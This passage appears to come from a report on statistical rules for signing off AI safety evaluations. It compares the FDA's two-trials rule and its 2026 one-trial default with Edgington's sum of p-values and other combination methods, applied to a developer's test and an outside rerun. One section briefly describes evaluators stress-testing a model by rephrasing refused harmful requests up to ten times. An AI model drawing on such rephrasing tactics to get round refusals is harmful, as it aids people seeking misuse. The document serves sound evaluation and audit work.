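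By then that route was the usual one. BioPharma Dive reports that more than half of the 49 new medicines of 2020 reached the market with one pivotal trial (a trial meant to support approval). For 2024, BioSpace's *FDA’s One Trial Policy Not a Revolution but a Potentially Risky Evolution* puts the share at 66%, using figures from the research firm AgencyIQ. Kaplan (2026), in *Changes in evidence used for FDA Novel Drug Approvals*, reviewed all novel drugs approved between 2016 and 2024 and found that from 2017 approvals most often relied on one study. He thinks this may bring treatments to patients sooner but worries about the strength of the evidence. Much of the trend comes from cancer and rare diseases, where second trials are often slow or hard to justify.

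The agency has also approved drugs that did not meet endpoints (the outcomes a trial sets out to improve) in their pivotal trials. Held cites Johnston and colleagues, who counted 21 among the 210 new drugs approved between 2018 and 2021. Fifteen of the 21 had more than one pivotal study. Held concludes that regulators already tolerate a weak result as long as another trial succeeds, and that a method such as Edgington's would formalize this tolerance. The count only partly supports him. Six of the drugs had only one pivotal study, so no second trial could have made up for a weak result. For 13 of the drugs, the reported reason for approval was success on other primary endpoints in a pivotal study, rather than a strong second trial making up for a near miss in the first.

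### The one-trial default of February 2026

In February 2026 the FDA's commissioner, Marty Makary, and Vinay Prasad, who ran its centre for vaccines and other biological products, announced that one trial plus confirmatory evidence would be the agency's default. In *One Pivotal Trial, the New Default Option for FDA Approval*, Prasad and Makary (2026) accept the arithmetic behind the old standard. For an inert substance, they write, a second trial cuts the chance of a false positive from 250 in 10,000 to 6 in 10,000, because its maker "must be lucky twice". They argue that this mattered most when companies had little idea how the substances they tested worked. Today, they say, a reviewer can also see whether a drug hits its biological target and whether intermediate measures change as expected. Their example is the leukaemia drug imatinib, which the FDA approved in 2001 based on blood counts,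 and whose effect later showed up in national death rates.

They add that a pivotal trial can cost $30 million to $150 million and take years, and that two badly designed trials can both give wrong results. Reviewers with only one trial could examine its control group and endpoints more closely. They also reserve the right to ask for a second trial when a drug's mechanism is "nebulous", when the outcome is short-term or a surrogate (a stand-in for what patients care about), or when the first trial is flawed.

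Prasad and Makary are right about bad design, but that doesn't show that one good trial is as reliable as two good ones. By their own figures, an inert drug is about 40 times as likely to succeed in one trial as in two. The confirmatory evidence has to make up that difference, and they do not estimate how often it would expose an inert drug. A single trial could match the old error rate if it had to reach a p-value of 0.000625. In the running example this takes 735 clean answers, almost the same total as two evaluations of 368. Robert Califf, a former commissioner, said that many of the large heart-disease trials he had worked on met roughly this standard. Prasad and Makary set no stricter statistical threshold for a single trial. European regulators, who have accepted single-study applications since 2001, ask for statistical evidence "considerably stronger than p<0.05", according to Clinical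 Supply Leader's *The "Super-Pivotal" Trial And Clinical Supply*.

Many of the objections concerned how the policy came about. *Experts react to FDA's shift to single pivotal trials for most drugs* (Al-Faruque, 2026) quotes Peter Pitts, a former associate commissioner, who asked what data and which stakeholders had informed a two-page opinion piece. Califf found the criteria reasonable but thought a journal article was too short to explain them. Richard Pazdur, who had long led the agency's cancer centre, said the change and the way it became public were among his reasons for leaving.

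Steven Grossman, a regulatory consultant, told BioSpace that the number of single-trial approvals might not rise much, but that the agency now has to explain why a second trial is necessary, whereas companies used to have to explain why one was enough. Harpreet Singh, a former FDA division director, pointed out that drugs for conditions such as diabetes are given to far more people than cancer drugs are, and that even one large trial may not show all their benefits and risks.

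Both officials have since left. AABB's *Vinay Prasad Resigning from FDA* (2026) reported in March that Prasad would leave at the end of April, and Michigan Public's *FDA commissioner resigns after tumultuous tenure* (2026) reported Makary's resignation on 12 May. The June draft guidance still keeps the single-trial route open across disease areas, but is more demanding than the February article. The FDA now generally expects either a "highly persuasive" trial or strong confirmatory evidence, and warns that one trial at the 0.025 level may not be enough when a drug had little chance of working. It also dropped a passage from the 2019 draft about one trial being legally and scientifically equivalent to two. Comments closed on 22 September. The draft is not binding, and the 1997 law still applies. In September the leaders of the European Medicines Agency argued against making one trial a "rigid,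 default position".

### Borrowing the rule for AI audits

The two-trial standard was always about whether a drug works. The FDA judges safety separately, by weighing benefits against risks, and notes in its draft that trials large enough to show that a drug works may be too small or too short to show that it is safe. The sixty years before the American change therefore don't prove that two passes make a product safe, and the change itself doesn't mean that replication is unnecessary. An assessor who applies the two-trials rule to the claim "this model is safe enough" is using it for a purpose that drug regulators did not.

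The word "independent" also means different things in the two fields. A drug company usually sponsors both of its pivotal trials, which are independent because they enrol different patients, and the regulator then examines the data. In an AI rerun, a different organisation does the testing. This guards against carelessness or wishful reporting by the developer, which a second trial from the same sponsor might not. But a rerun deliberately copies the original design, including any flaws. According to the FDA draft, two trials with different designs may be more persuasive for that reason.

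Prasad and Makary's arguments for a single trial apply poorly to AI evaluations. A second drug trial is very expensive, while a few hundred more automated requests cost little once an evaluator has access to the model. Rerunning a study with human novices or expert attackers can still be expensive. Their exceptions to the single-trial standard also fit AI evaluations rather well. Researchers cannot yet explain a model's refusals the way a pharmacologist can explain the effect of a drug that blocks a known enzyme, and a score on a set of test requests is a surrogate for harm in the world.

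Confirmatory evidence is also harder to find. The FDA considers the strongest kind to be good trials of the same drug in a related disease, or of similar drugs. The nearest equivalent for a model would be test results from its predecessor or from another version of it. But refusals can change sharply between versions, as they did between the two variants of GPT-6.2 Astra that SecureBio tested. Records of how a model behaves in use would be better evidence, but they are available only after the release decision.

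One part of the FDA's practice does transfer easily. The agency may accept a significance level looser than 0.025 if the company justifies it and agrees on it with the agency in advance. An assessor could handle a near miss such as Case A the same way. If the developer and the assessor had agreed on a level of 0.03 before the first request, 360 clean answers would have passed, and the overall error rate would have been at most 0.03 × 0.03 = 0.0009, or about 1 in 1,100, instead of 1 in 1,600.

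## Applying Edgington's sum of p-values

Edgington's method lets Case A pass without raising the overall error rate, whereas a looser significance level would raise it. In exchange, the method rejects some pairs of results that the two-trials rule accepts, including Case B.

Edgington published the method in *The Journal of Psychology* in 1972. Held recommended it for drug trials, and *The assessment of replicability using the sum of p-values* (Held, Pawel and Micheloud, 2024) adapted it to an original study and its replication.

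### A triangle with the same area as the square

Suppose the model's harm rate is exactly at the limit, the two evaluations are independent, and a p-value can take any value between 0 and 1. (Counts of harmful answers break this last assumption, with consequences described below.) Each p-value is then equally likely to fall anywhere in that range, so the two results are a random point in a square with p_o along the bottom and p_r up the side. The square has an area of 1, so the chance that the point lands in a given region equals the region's area.

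The two-trials rule accepts points in a small square in the corner nearest zero, with sides of length α and an area of α². Edgington's method accepts points where p_o + p_r is at most some limit b. These points form a right-angled triangle in the same corner, with two sides of length b and an area of b²/2. The two rules have the same overall error rate if the areas are equal:

b²/2 = α², so b = √2 · α.

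With α at 0.025, b is about 0.0354.

The same reasoning gives a combined p-value. If the two p-values add up to s, the chance of a sum that small or smaller is the area of the triangle with sides s, so the combined p-value is

(p_o + p_r)²/2,

and the assessor accepts the claim if this is at most 0.000625. The formula holds for sums up to 1. Larger sums need a different one, but they are far too large to pass anyway.

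The triangle and the small square share about 83% of their area. The triangle excludes the square's outer corner, where both p-values are below 0.025 but neither is much below it. It includes two slivers outside the square, where one p-value is between 0.025 and 0.0354 and the other is below about 0.01. The two slivers have a combined area of 0.000107, the same as the excluded corner.

Which rule gives the smaller combined p-value depends on how unequal the results are. Edgington's combined p-value is twice that of the two-trials rule when the two p-values are equal, and about half when one of them is close to zero. Two equal p-values therefore pass Edgington's method only if each is at most 0.0177, but a pair with one p-value of up to 0.0354 can pass if the other is small enough.

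An assessor who dislikes that higher ceiling could accept the claim only if the sum is at most 0.025. As Held points out, this halves the overall error rate, to 1 in 3,200. But every pair of p-values that passes would also pass the two-trials rule, so Case A would still fail.

An assessor also can't use both rules and accept the claim if it passes either one. The acceptance region would then be the small square plus the two slivers, with an area of 0.00073, or about 1 in 1,370. This is somewhat larger than the rate the assessor would report. Held wants researchers to write down the method and the maximum number of studies before the project starts.

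### Case A passes and Case B fails

| | p_o | p_r | Sum (limit 0.0354) | Combined p-value, Edgington | Combined p-value, two-trials rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Case A | 0.0268 | 0.0024 | 0.0292 | 0.00043 | 0.00072 |
| Case B | 0.0219 | 0.0219 | 0.0439 | 0.00096 | 0.00048 |

A combined p-value has to be at most 0.000625, so the two rules give opposite verdicts in both cases.

Held and colleagues describe the limit on the sum as a budget. In Case A, the developer's p-value uses about three quarters of it and leaves 0.0085 for the rerun, whose p-value is only 0.0024. But with a single harmful answer in the rerun, the claim would have failed, even though the rerun would still have passed on its own. In Case B, each p-value is below the limit, but their sum exceeds it.

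The sum hardly changes when a strong result becomes an overwhelming one. If the outside evaluator in Case A had collected 6,000 clean answers instead of 600, the sum would have fallen only from 0.0292 to 0.0268. This prevents one very large evaluation from deciding the outcome by itself, though it looks wasteful.

When two evaluations are the same size, Edgington's method requires more clean answers than the two-trials rule does. With a 1% limit, each evaluation needs at least 402 requests, compared with 368 under the two-trials rule. If both testers send 400, even a model that never gives a harmful answer will fail under Edgington's method.

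### Counts make a false sign-off rarer than the formula allows

With 360 requests, the smallest possible p-value is 0.027, when no answers are harmful, and the next smallest is 0.124, when one is. In Case A's design, the sum stays within the limit only if all 960 answers are harmless. For a model with a harm rate of exactly 1%, the probability of this is 0.99^960, or about 1 in 15,500, which is roughly a tenth of the method's nominal error rate.

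The same thing happens whenever a p-value comes from a count. *Hypothesis testing with e-values* (2024) notes that under the null hypothesis, p-values from a binomial test tend to be larger than if they were uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, and average more than one half. Their sums are also too large, so the assessor errs towards refusing sign-off. That is the better error for a safety claim, but it makes safe models fail more often than necessary.

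A common remedy is the mid-p-value, which counts only half of the probability of the observed result. For a clean evaluation it is half the ordinary p-value, so the sum in Case B would drop to 0.0219 and the claim would pass. However, mid-p-values do not guarantee the error rate. Suppose each tester sends 333 requests and gets only clean answers. The mid-p-values add up to 0.0352, just within the limit, but a model with a 1% harm rate would produce this result with probability 0.00124, twice what the assessor meant to allow. *Meta-analysis of mid-p-values* (2015) proves that mid-p-values can be safe in an adjusted version of Fisher's method, which multiplies p-values, but the proof does not cover sums.

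Calculating the error rate exactly is safer. Before the tests begin, the assessor lists the possible pairs of counts from the smallest summed p-value to the largest and works out how likely each pair is for a model at the limit. The assessor then accepts pairs in that order while their total probability stays within 0.000625. In Case A's design, two clean evaluations have a probability of 0.00006. The next pair, a clean developer evaluation and a rerun with one harmful answer, has a probability of 0.00039 and is also accepted, but adding the pair after that would push the total over 0.000625.

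In Case B's design, two clean evaluations have a probability of 0.00048, so they would pass too. Case B therefore fails under the standard limit partly because that limit doesn't account for the gaps between possible p-values. An assessor who reports the failure should say so.

Exact calculation requires both testers to fix their numbers of requests in advance, and it no longer caps a single p-value at 0.0354. With 300 requests from the developer and 700 from the evaluator, for example, two clean results would pass although p_o is 0.049. An assessor who wants the cap has to add it as a separate condition. The standard limit works for any pair of valid p-values without such planning, and the verdicts on Cases A and B above use it.

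### Why not merge the answers?

Case A would also pass if the assessor pooled all 960 answers, and there is a reasonable argument for pooling. Held notes that if two studies of equal size measure the same effect, a test on the pooled results is the best available test of whether that effect is zero. Summing the two p-values instead discards some of the evidence.

But pooling can hide a rerun that is too small to provide much evidence, just as it can hide a bad one. Suppose the developer reports 900 clean answers and an outside auditor collects only 60, also clean. The merged data are the same as in Case A, 960 clean answers out of 960, and the claim passes easily. Yet the auditor's p-value is 0.55, so the claim rests almost entirely on the developer's reported results. It fails under Edgington's method because the two p-values sum to 0.55.

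Stouffer's method has the same defect. It converts each p-value into a z-value (how many standard errors the result is from the null hypothesis) and averages these, usually giving larger studies more weight. If the weights are based on precision, the method is equivalent to a fixed-effect meta-analysis, which assumes that all the studies measure one true effect. For the 900 and 60 clean answers, it gives a combined p-value of about 0.0002, so the claim passes.

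Fisher's method narrowly rejects the claim, with a combined p-value of 0.00069. Eleven more clean answers in the developer's evaluation would reverse that result, even with no more data from the auditor.

Held and colleagues calculate how often this would mislead an assessor. Suppose the original study has a p-value of 0.0001, about as strong as the evidence from the developer's 900 clean answers, and the true effect in the replication is zero. An assessor using Fisher's method would still declare success 58% of the time. With a fixed-effect meta-analysis of two studies of the same size, the figure would be 20%. Among 138 published replications, Held and colleagues found three that passed under Fisher's method even though the estimated effect was in the wrong direction, and one that passed under meta-analysis.

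*Choosing Between Methods of Combining p-values* (2017) compares methods by whether the smaller or the larger p-value affects the result more. Fisher's method is more sensitive to the smaller, while Pearson's, which multiplies the values of 1 − p, is more sensitive to the larger. The paper treats Edgington's and Stouffer's methods as compromises because both combine p-values of 0 and 1 into 0.5. But only small p-values matter for sign-off, and the paper notes that Edgington's method is nearly identical to Pearson's in that range. Calling it a compromise is therefore a little misleading for sign-off, because the weaker result dominates.

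The paper also cites a proof that any method is the best one for some situation, provided that lowering one p-value never weakens the combined evidence. An assessor therefore can't choose a method on mathematical grounds alone and has to decide what the rerun is for. If one evaluator splits a single test over two weeks because of limited access, the second week isn't needed as a check on the first, and merging the answers makes sense. But if the rerun is meant to check a developer's account of its own model because outsiders have reason to doubt it, merging the answers defeats that purpose.

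### How often a true claim passes

Held simulated a million pairs of drug trial results for each of several combinations of power and counted how often each method declared success when the drug worked. All the methods had the same overall error rate, 0.000625.

| Power of the two trials | Two-trials rule | Edgington | Harmonic mean test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% and 90% | 81% | 84% | 87% |
| 90% and 80% | 72% | 76% | 79% |
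| 90% and 60% | 54% | 59% | 62% |
| Largest single p-value that can pass | 0.025 | 0.035 | 0.065 |

The harmonic mean test, which Held proposed earlier, has the highest power in the table, but it allows a weaker result in one trial, so a trial with a p-value of 0.06 could count towards approval. Held tentatively recommends Edgington's method because it gains some power while raising the ceiling only modestly, and because it is easy to explain.

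Edgington's method gains power because p-values cluster near zero when a claim is true, so a weak result in one trial is usually paired with a strong result in the other. If both trials have 90% power, about 3.5% of pairs land in the slivers that the method adds and only about 0.2% in the corner that it removes. When the claim is false in both trials, pairs are equally likely to land in either area, so the overall error rate does not change.

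An increase from 81% to 84% is not large. Held estimates that it would let a company reach the old success rate with about 6% fewer patients. The method also does little for a weak original study, however large its replication. Held and colleagues calculate that if the original has 80% power, the chance of overall success can't exceed 80% under the two-trials rule or 84% under Edgington's method. If the original has 40% power, the maximums are 40% and 46%.

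All these figures assume that p-values can take any value between 0 and 1. The comparison can come out very differently when the p-values are computed from counts, because they can then take only certain values. The next table gives the chance that a model with a harm rate of 0.1% passes both evaluations when the limit is 1% and each tester sends the same number of requests.

| Requests in each evaluation | Two-trials rule | Edgington |
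|---|---|---|
| 380 | 47% | 0% |
| 500 | 37% | 37% |
| 540 | 34% | 71% |
| 600 | 77% | 77% |
| 700 | 71% | 83% |

With 380 requests in each evaluation, Edgington's method can never accept the claim. With 540, a single harmful answer gives a p-value of 0.028. The two-trials rule then rejects the claim, but Edgington's method accepts it if the other evaluation has no harmful answers. With 600, both rules allow one harmful answer in each evaluation, and they always give the same result. Adding requests can lower the chance of passing, because the model has more chances to give a harmful answer. This continues until there are enough requests for the rule to allow another one. In every row, a model with a 1% harm rate passes with a probability below 0.0005.

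So the number of requests matters more here than the choice of rule. Increasing it from 540 to 600 more than doubles the chance of passing under the two-trials rule, while switching to Edgington's method at 600 leaves that chance unchanged. A developer and an evaluator can work out such a table in a few minutes before they begin, and relying instead on the 3-point gain from the drug-trial simulations would be a mistake.

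The simulations also assume that the true effect does not shift from one study to the next. *Evaluating the applicability of replication success metrics in animal-to-human translation* (Huang, Pawel and colleagues, 2026) dropped that assumption. It simulated animal studies followed by a human trial under 648 sets of conditions and compared nine ways of judging whether the human result confirmed the animal one. Edgington's method generally had somewhat more power than the two-trials rule, and it controlled false positives when the true effects did not vary. When effects varied between human studies, false positives rose for every method, but least for the two-trials rule. Meta-analysis did far worse, with a rate of up to 40% in the most extreme conditions.

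Animal and human studies differ much more than a developer's test and a close rerun of it do. But a model's harm rate can also change with the test conditions, and neither rule's error rate accounts for that.

### Two changed verdicts in 138 replications

Held and colleagues applied both rules to 138 original findings and their replications from four large projects in psychology, economics, the social sciences and experimental philosophy. The two rules gave the same success rate in the social sciences project (61.9%) and in the philosophy project (76.7%). Edgington's method gave a higher rate than the two-trials rule in psychology (31.9% compared with 30.4%) and in economics (61.1% compared with 55.6%).

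Only two verdicts changed. One was for a 2008 psychology study by Schmidt and Besner on the Stroop effect, in which people are slower to name the colour a word is printed in when the word spells a different colour. The original p-value was 0.028 and the replication's was below 0.0001. The other was for a 2012 economics experiment by Ambrus and Greiner on costly punishment, with p-values of 0.027 and 0.006. In both pairs, as in Case A, the original result narrowly missed the threshold and the rerun was strong.

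The data included six near misses, four in psychology and two in economics, because the projects had chosen to replicate a few findings that the original authors presented as positive even though the results fell just short of significance. Under the two-trials rule, those six replications could not have succeeded, and neither could the rerun in Case A.

The reanalysis cannot show which rule is more accurate, because nobody knows for certain which of the 138 effects are real. Original studies with smaller p-values did replicate more often, which gives some indirect support for treating p-values as matters of degree. It therefore makes sense to accept a slightly weaker replication when the original result was strong.

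No pair changed from success under the two-trials rule to failure under Edgington's method. AI evaluations might well produce more pairs like Case B, because a tester who knows that 368 clean answers are enough has little reason to collect many more. Two evaluations planned this way will both have p-values just under 0.025.

### Reporting a combined estimate

Sign-off is a yes-or-no decision, but people who rely on it will also want to know how high the harm rate could be. *Combined P-value Functions for Compatible Effect Estimation and Hypothesis Testing* (Pawel, Roos and Held, 2025) shows how to get an estimate and an interval from the same rule that produced the verdict. The assessor repeats the calculation for every possible harm rate, not just the 1% limit, and the rates that the data fail to rule out form the interval.

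Without such a method, the interval can contradict the verdict. Pawel and colleagues illustrate this with RESPIRE 1 and RESPIRE 2, two trials of the antibiotic ciprofloxacin for a chronic lung disease. For the 14-day treatment, the p-values were 0.004 and 0.144, so the drug failed the two-trials rule. But a fixed-effect meta-analysis of the same trials gave a 95% confidence interval that excluded zero effect. Part of the conflict arises because the 95% interval is less strict than the rule, which tests each trial at 0.025 and so corresponds to a single test at 0.000625. A 99.875% interval, which matches that level, does include zero. But matching the levels doesn't always remove the conflict. If the two-trials rule uses a level of 0.05 instead, the drug still fails, while the corresponding meta-analytic interval excludes zero.

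For Cases A and B, the highest harm rates that each rule leaves open at the 0.000625 level are as follows.

| | Two-trials rule | Edgington | Merged data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Case A | 1.02% | 0.95% | 0.77% |
| Case B | 0.97% | 1.06% | 0.97% |

A claim passes when the figure is at or below 1%, so the table gives the same verdicts and shows how close they were. Few people are used to confidence levels this high, and Pawel and colleagues suggest also giving a conventional interval. At the usual one-sided 97.5% level, the upper limit from Edgington's method is 0.49% in Case A and 0.57% in Case B.

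When the outcome is a score rather than a count, the method also gives a simple point estimate, which is the average of the two results weighted by one over their standard errors. A fixed-effect meta-analysis weights them by one over the squared standard errors, which gives the more precise study even more weight. Suppose a developer finds that novices with its model score 1 point lower on a laboratory-planning test than novices without it, with a standard error of 2. An outside evaluator finds that they score 2 points higher, with a standard error of 1. Edgington's method gives a combined advantage of 1.0 points (95% interval −2.5 to 2.9), while meta-analysis gives 1.4 (−0.4 to 3.2).

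Edgington's interval is wider than the meta-analytic interval because the two studies disagree. It contains both studies' estimates, whereas the meta-analytic interval excludes the developer's. But the upper end of Edgington's interval, which is the end that matters for safety, is lower, because the developer's imprecise and favourable result counts for more than it does in the meta-analysis. An assessor who sees this pattern should report both intervals.

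*Edgington's Combination Method for Two-Study Meta-Analysis* (Pawel, Fontana and colleagues, 2026) reports the one large test of these intervals on real data, using 1,226 pairs of medical studies from the database of Germany's Institute for Quality and Efficiency in Health Care. Edgington's interval contained both studies' estimates in every pair, while the fixed-effect interval did so in about three quarters of them. The two methods agreed on statistical significance at the 5% level in 91% of pairs. Edgington's interval could be narrower than the fixed-effect interval when the two results were nearly identical and similarly precise, but it could become extremely wide when the studies had very unequal precision. The researchers reduced this width by giving more weight to the more precise study. They think the institute should wait for a systematic simulation study before it replaces its standard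 method.

Edgington's method has another advantage for safety claims, noted in *A comparison of combined p-value functions for meta-analysis* (2024), which is that it gives the same interval whichever direction the one-sided p-values point. With Fisher's method, an assessor who measured evidence of safety would get a different interval from one who measured evidence of danger, even from the same data. For counts the symmetry is only approximate, because the p-values in both directions include the probability of the observed result.

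A pocket calculator is enough to reach a verdict on two evaluations. Power calculations and intervals are easier in the statistical language R. According to its R-universe page, the ReplicationSuccess package now has functions for Edgington's combined p-value, for power and for sample size. Two other packages, twotrials and confMeta, compute combined estimates and intervals.

The twotrials package takes estimates and standard errors as input and assumes that the estimates are normally distributed. This suits test scores but not evaluations that find no harmful answers, because the usual formula then gives a standard error of zero. Pawel, Roos and Held leave exact distributions to future research. Until the package supports them, testers who count harmful answers have to calculate the two binomial p-values themselves and add them together for each harm rate they want to check.

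## What the error guarantee becomes once the developer's result is known

Before either evaluation begins, both rules limit the chance of an unsafe model passing by luck to 1 in 1,600. But an outside evaluator usually knows the developer's p-value before starting a rerun, which changes that chance. Under the two-trials rule, it is 2.5% if the developer's result passed. Under Edgington's method, it is between zero and 3.5%, depending on that p-value.

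### Three error rates, three null hypotheses

Micheloud, Balabdaoui and Held (2023), in *Assessing replicability with the sceptical p-value*, distinguish three error rates. Each is the probability of accepting a false claim, but they differ in where the claim is false and what the assessor already knows.

| Error rate | Null hypothesis | Two-trials rule | Edgington |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall | The claim is false in both evaluations | 0.000625 | 0.000625 |
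| Partial | The claim is false in at least one evaluation | At most 0.025 | At most 0.0354 |
| Conditional | The claim is false in the rerun, and the assessor knows p_o | 0.025 if p_o is at most 0.025, otherwise 0 | 0.0354 − p_o, or 0 if p_o is larger than 0.0354 |

A claim about a model can be true in one evaluation and false in the other because the harm rate depends on how the tester presents the requests. The same model can be below the limit in the developer's test and above it in the rerun.

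All three rates come from a single curve. Once the developer has reported p_o, each rule sets a limit on p_r that depends on p_o. *Optimal monotone conditional error functions* (2024) calls this limit the conditional error function, A. The assessor accepts the claim if p_r is at most A(p_o). For the two-trials rule, A is 0.025 until p_o reaches 0.025, where it drops to zero. For Edgington's method, A falls in a straight line from 0.0354 to zero as p_o increases.

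The conditional error rate is the height of the curve at the developer's actual p-value, because if the model is exactly at the limit in the rerun, p_r falls at or below any given value with a probability equal to that value. The overall error rate is the area under the curve, which is 0.000625 for both rules. The partial error rate, when the claim is true in the developer's evaluation and false in the rerun, is an average of the heights, weighted by how often the developer's evaluation produces each p_o. An average can't exceed the highest point of the curve, so this rate is at most 0.025 for the two-trials rule and 0.0354 for Edgington's.

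Micheloud and colleagues consider the conditional rate "of primary interest" because researchers usually design a replication after seeing the original result.

### What the developer's p-value leaves for the rerun

The next table gives the conditional error rate for five developer results. The last column adds Fisher's method at the same overall error rate.

| p_o | Two-trials rule | Edgington | Fisher |
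|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 2.5% | 3.53% | 58% |
| 0.001 | 2.5% | 3.44% | 5.8% |
| 0.0104 | 2.5% | 2.5% | 0.56% |
| 0.0268 (Case A) | 0 | 0.85% | 0.22% |
| 0.04 | 0 | 0 | 0.15% |

The two-trials rule and Edgington's method set the same threshold for the rerun when p_o is (√2 − 1) · α, or about 0.0104. With a 1% limit on the harm rate, a developer needs 455 clean answers to reach that p-value. A stronger developer result makes the rerun easier to pass under Edgington's method, and a weaker one makes it harder.

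Under Edgington's method, once the developer's p-value, p_o, is small, lowering it further barely changes the conditional error rate. Held and colleagues calculate that lowering p_o from 0.001 to 0.0001 raises this rate by only 0.09 percentage points, whereas under Fisher's method it rises tenfold.

The table shows zeros for the two-trials rule because the rule cannot lead to a sign-off after a p_o of 0.0268. Edgington's method can still lead to one in Case A, but only if the rerun's p-value is at most 0.0085, about a third of what the two-trials rule allows after a developer result that passed. The actual risk of a false sign-off is lower still, because all 600 answers in the rerun must be clean, and a model with a 1% harm rate produces this result only 0.24% of the time.

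In Case B, the developer's p-value leaves 0.0134 for the rerun, which 380 requests can't reach even if every answer is clean.

### Why nothing rescues Case A for free

No sensible rule can clear Case A and still keep the partial error rate at 0.025. If a rule never accepts a p-value above 0.025 from either evaluation, every pair it accepts also passes the two-trials rule, which requires only that both p-values be at most 0.025. Held makes the stronger claim that limiting the partial error rate to 0.025 has the same effect, which takes a few lines to prove.

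Suppose a rule uses only the two p-values, and a smaller p-value never turns an acceptance into a refusal. Suppose also that the rule accepts some pair p_o = x and p_r = y, with y above 0.025.

1. The rule must then also accept every pair in which p_o is at most x and p_r is at most y.
2. Consider a model that never gives a harmful answer in the developer's test, and a developer that sends so many requests that p_o is certain to be below x.
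3. In the rerun, the same model is exactly at the limit, so p_r is at most y with probability y.
4. The assessor therefore wrongly accepts the claim with probability y, which is more than 0.025.

So a rule with a partial error rate of at most 0.025 can't accept any pair in which p_r is above 0.025. The same argument with the evaluations exchanged rules out any pair in which p_o is above 0.025. The rule can therefore accept only pairs in the two-trials rule's square.

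Clearing Case A therefore requires a looser limit on at least one evaluation, and the assessor has to decide which. Edgington's method raises both limits to 0.0354. A weighted version, which counts the rerun's p-value twice, raises the developer's limit to 0.05 and leaves the rerun's at 0.025. The stricter version of Edgington's method, which requires a sum of at most 0.025, raises neither. Its conditional error rate is 0.025 − p_o, so every rerun is harder to pass than under the two-trials rule.

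Djordjilović, Sofer and Dreyfuss (2025), in *Directional replicability*, describe a general method that gives the same result. To show that an effect is real in at least r of n studies, a researcher sets aside the r − 1 smallest p-values, since these may come from studies in which the effect really exists, and combines the rest. If the effect has to be real in both of two studies, only the larger p-value remains. Case B's p-value for the claim that the effect holds in both evaluations is therefore 0.0219, not the 0.00048 that comes from squaring it. The second evaluation extends the claim from one test to two without lowering the p-value.

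The sceptical p-value, an earlier measure of replication success by Held, shows the same trade-off. It imagines a sceptic whose prior doubts are just strong enough to make the original result unconvincing, and measures how strongly the replication conflicts with those doubts. The first version required both p-values to be below 0.025 and was much stricter than the two-trials rule. Micheloud and colleagues recalibrated it to raise the overall error rate to 0.000625, which raised the limit on a single p-value to 0.065 for two studies of equal size and to 0.14 for a replication ten times as large as the original.

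Even with a limit of 0.14, the conditional error rate stays below 5% if researchers size the replication for a power of 80%, 90% or 95%. They need a very large replication only when the original result is weak, because the replication then has to meet a strict limit. The worst-case partial error rate can therefore be a poor guide to the risk after a particular developer result.

#### Rules that punish better results

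The proof fails without its assumption that lowering a p-value never turns a pass into a fail. In *Optimal Tests of the Composite Null Hypothesis Arising in Mediation Analysis*, Miles and Chambaz (2021) study whether an exposure affects an outcome through an intermediate step, which requires two effects to be real. The usual test requires both to be significant, much like the two-trials rule. Miles and Chambaz construct a test that passes whenever the usual test does, and in some other cases, with the same maximum error rate.

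A version for one-sided p-values divides the range from 0 to 1 into 40 bands of width 0.025 and accepts the claim whenever both p-values fall in the same band. Whatever p_o is, a model at the limit has a 2.5% chance of a p_r in the same band. But this rule would accept the claim with p-values of 0.51 and 0.52, and not with 0.51 and 0.001. Van Garderen and van Giersbergen (2020), in *A Nearly Similar Powerful Test for Mediation*, prove that a test whose error rate is exactly α everywhere under the null hypothesis exists only when α is one divided by a whole number, as 0.025 is. They call the properties of that test "objectionable".

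These tests would be disastrous for a safety claim. A model far above the limit produces p-values close to 1 in both evaluations, so both would land in the top band and the model would pass almost every time. Miles and Chambaz don't face this problem because they study effects that may go in either direction, and they acknowledge that their tests sacrifice some interpretability for power. They also credit van Garderen and van Giersbergen with showing that the usual test is the most powerful one under which stronger results never count against the claim. An assessor of safety claims should insist on that property and accept the trade-off.

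### One model in two harnesses

A harness is the prompts, tools, control loop and budget a tester uses to run a model. Suppose a developer sends each harmful request once, in plain words, while an outside evaluator uses a program that rephrases a refused request up to ten times. Suppose also that the model complies with 0.1% of requests in the developer's harness and 1% in the evaluator's. A difference this large is plausible, since repeated sampling alone had a much larger effect in the experiment by Angell and colleagues.

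In this example, the model's harm rate really is low on the developer's harness, so the developer's small p-value is not a mistake. But people who want to misuse the model will rephrase their requests, so the claim that matters for release is false. The partial error rate covers this model, but the overall error rate doesn't, because the claim is true in one of the two evaluations.

Held simulated how often each method wrongly declares success when one of two drug trials has no true effect and the other has a given power to detect a real one.

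| Power of the trial with a real effect | Two-trials rule | Edgington | Harmonic mean test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 2.2% | 3.0% | 3.8% |
| 80% | 2.0% | 2.5% | 3.1% |
| 60% | 1.5% | 1.8% | 2.1% |
| Upper limit | 2.5% | 3.5% | 6.5% |

The figures for the two-trials rule are 2.5% multiplied by the power of the other trial. For every method, a more powerful trial of the real effect makes a false success more likely. In the AI example, a developer with a weak harness and a large budget raises the error rate towards its upper limit, which is 1 in 40 under the two-trials rule and about 1 in 28 under Edgington's method. The outside evaluator would need 368 clean answers under the two-trials rule and as few as 333 under Edgington's method.

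#### Which rate should decide?

Using the overall rate is defensible. If the outside evaluator uses the developer's harness and draws requests from the same population, the model has only one harm rate, so the claim can't be true in one evaluation and false in the other. Held also wants a fair comparison with the two-trials rule, so he keeps the overall rate constant and lets the partial rate rise by a limited amount. Micheloud and colleagues cite the statistician Rosenkranz, who considered 5% a sensible limit in this context, and Edgington's 3.5% is below it.

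But exact reruns are rare, and an assessor who fully trusted the developer's harness would have less reason to ask for one. To estimate roughly how much the mixed cases matter, suppose 1,000 models are all exactly at the limit in the outside evaluator's harness. In the developer's harness, 900 of them are also at the limit, while the other 100 are safe enough to pass the developer's test 90% of the time.

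| Expected false sign-offs | Two-trials rule | Edgington |
|---|---|---|
| 900 models unsafe in both harnesses | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| 100 models unsafe only in the evaluator's harness | 2.2 | 3.0 |

The mixed cases are a tenth of the unsafe models but account for about four fifths of the false sign-offs. They would still account for half if they were only 2% or 3% of the unsafe models. If the 900 models were well above the limit instead of exactly at it, they would account for an even smaller share of the errors.

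The partial rate therefore seems the better basis for sign-off, except when the rerun is close to an exact copy. An assessor who advertises an error rate of 1 in 1,600 is relying on the developer's harness to catch unsafe models, which is what the rerun should check. When the developer's test has 90% power, the partial rate is about a third higher for Edgington's method than for the two-trials rule. Whether clearing near misses justifies that increase depends on how bad it is to turn away a safe model or ask its developer for a new evaluation.

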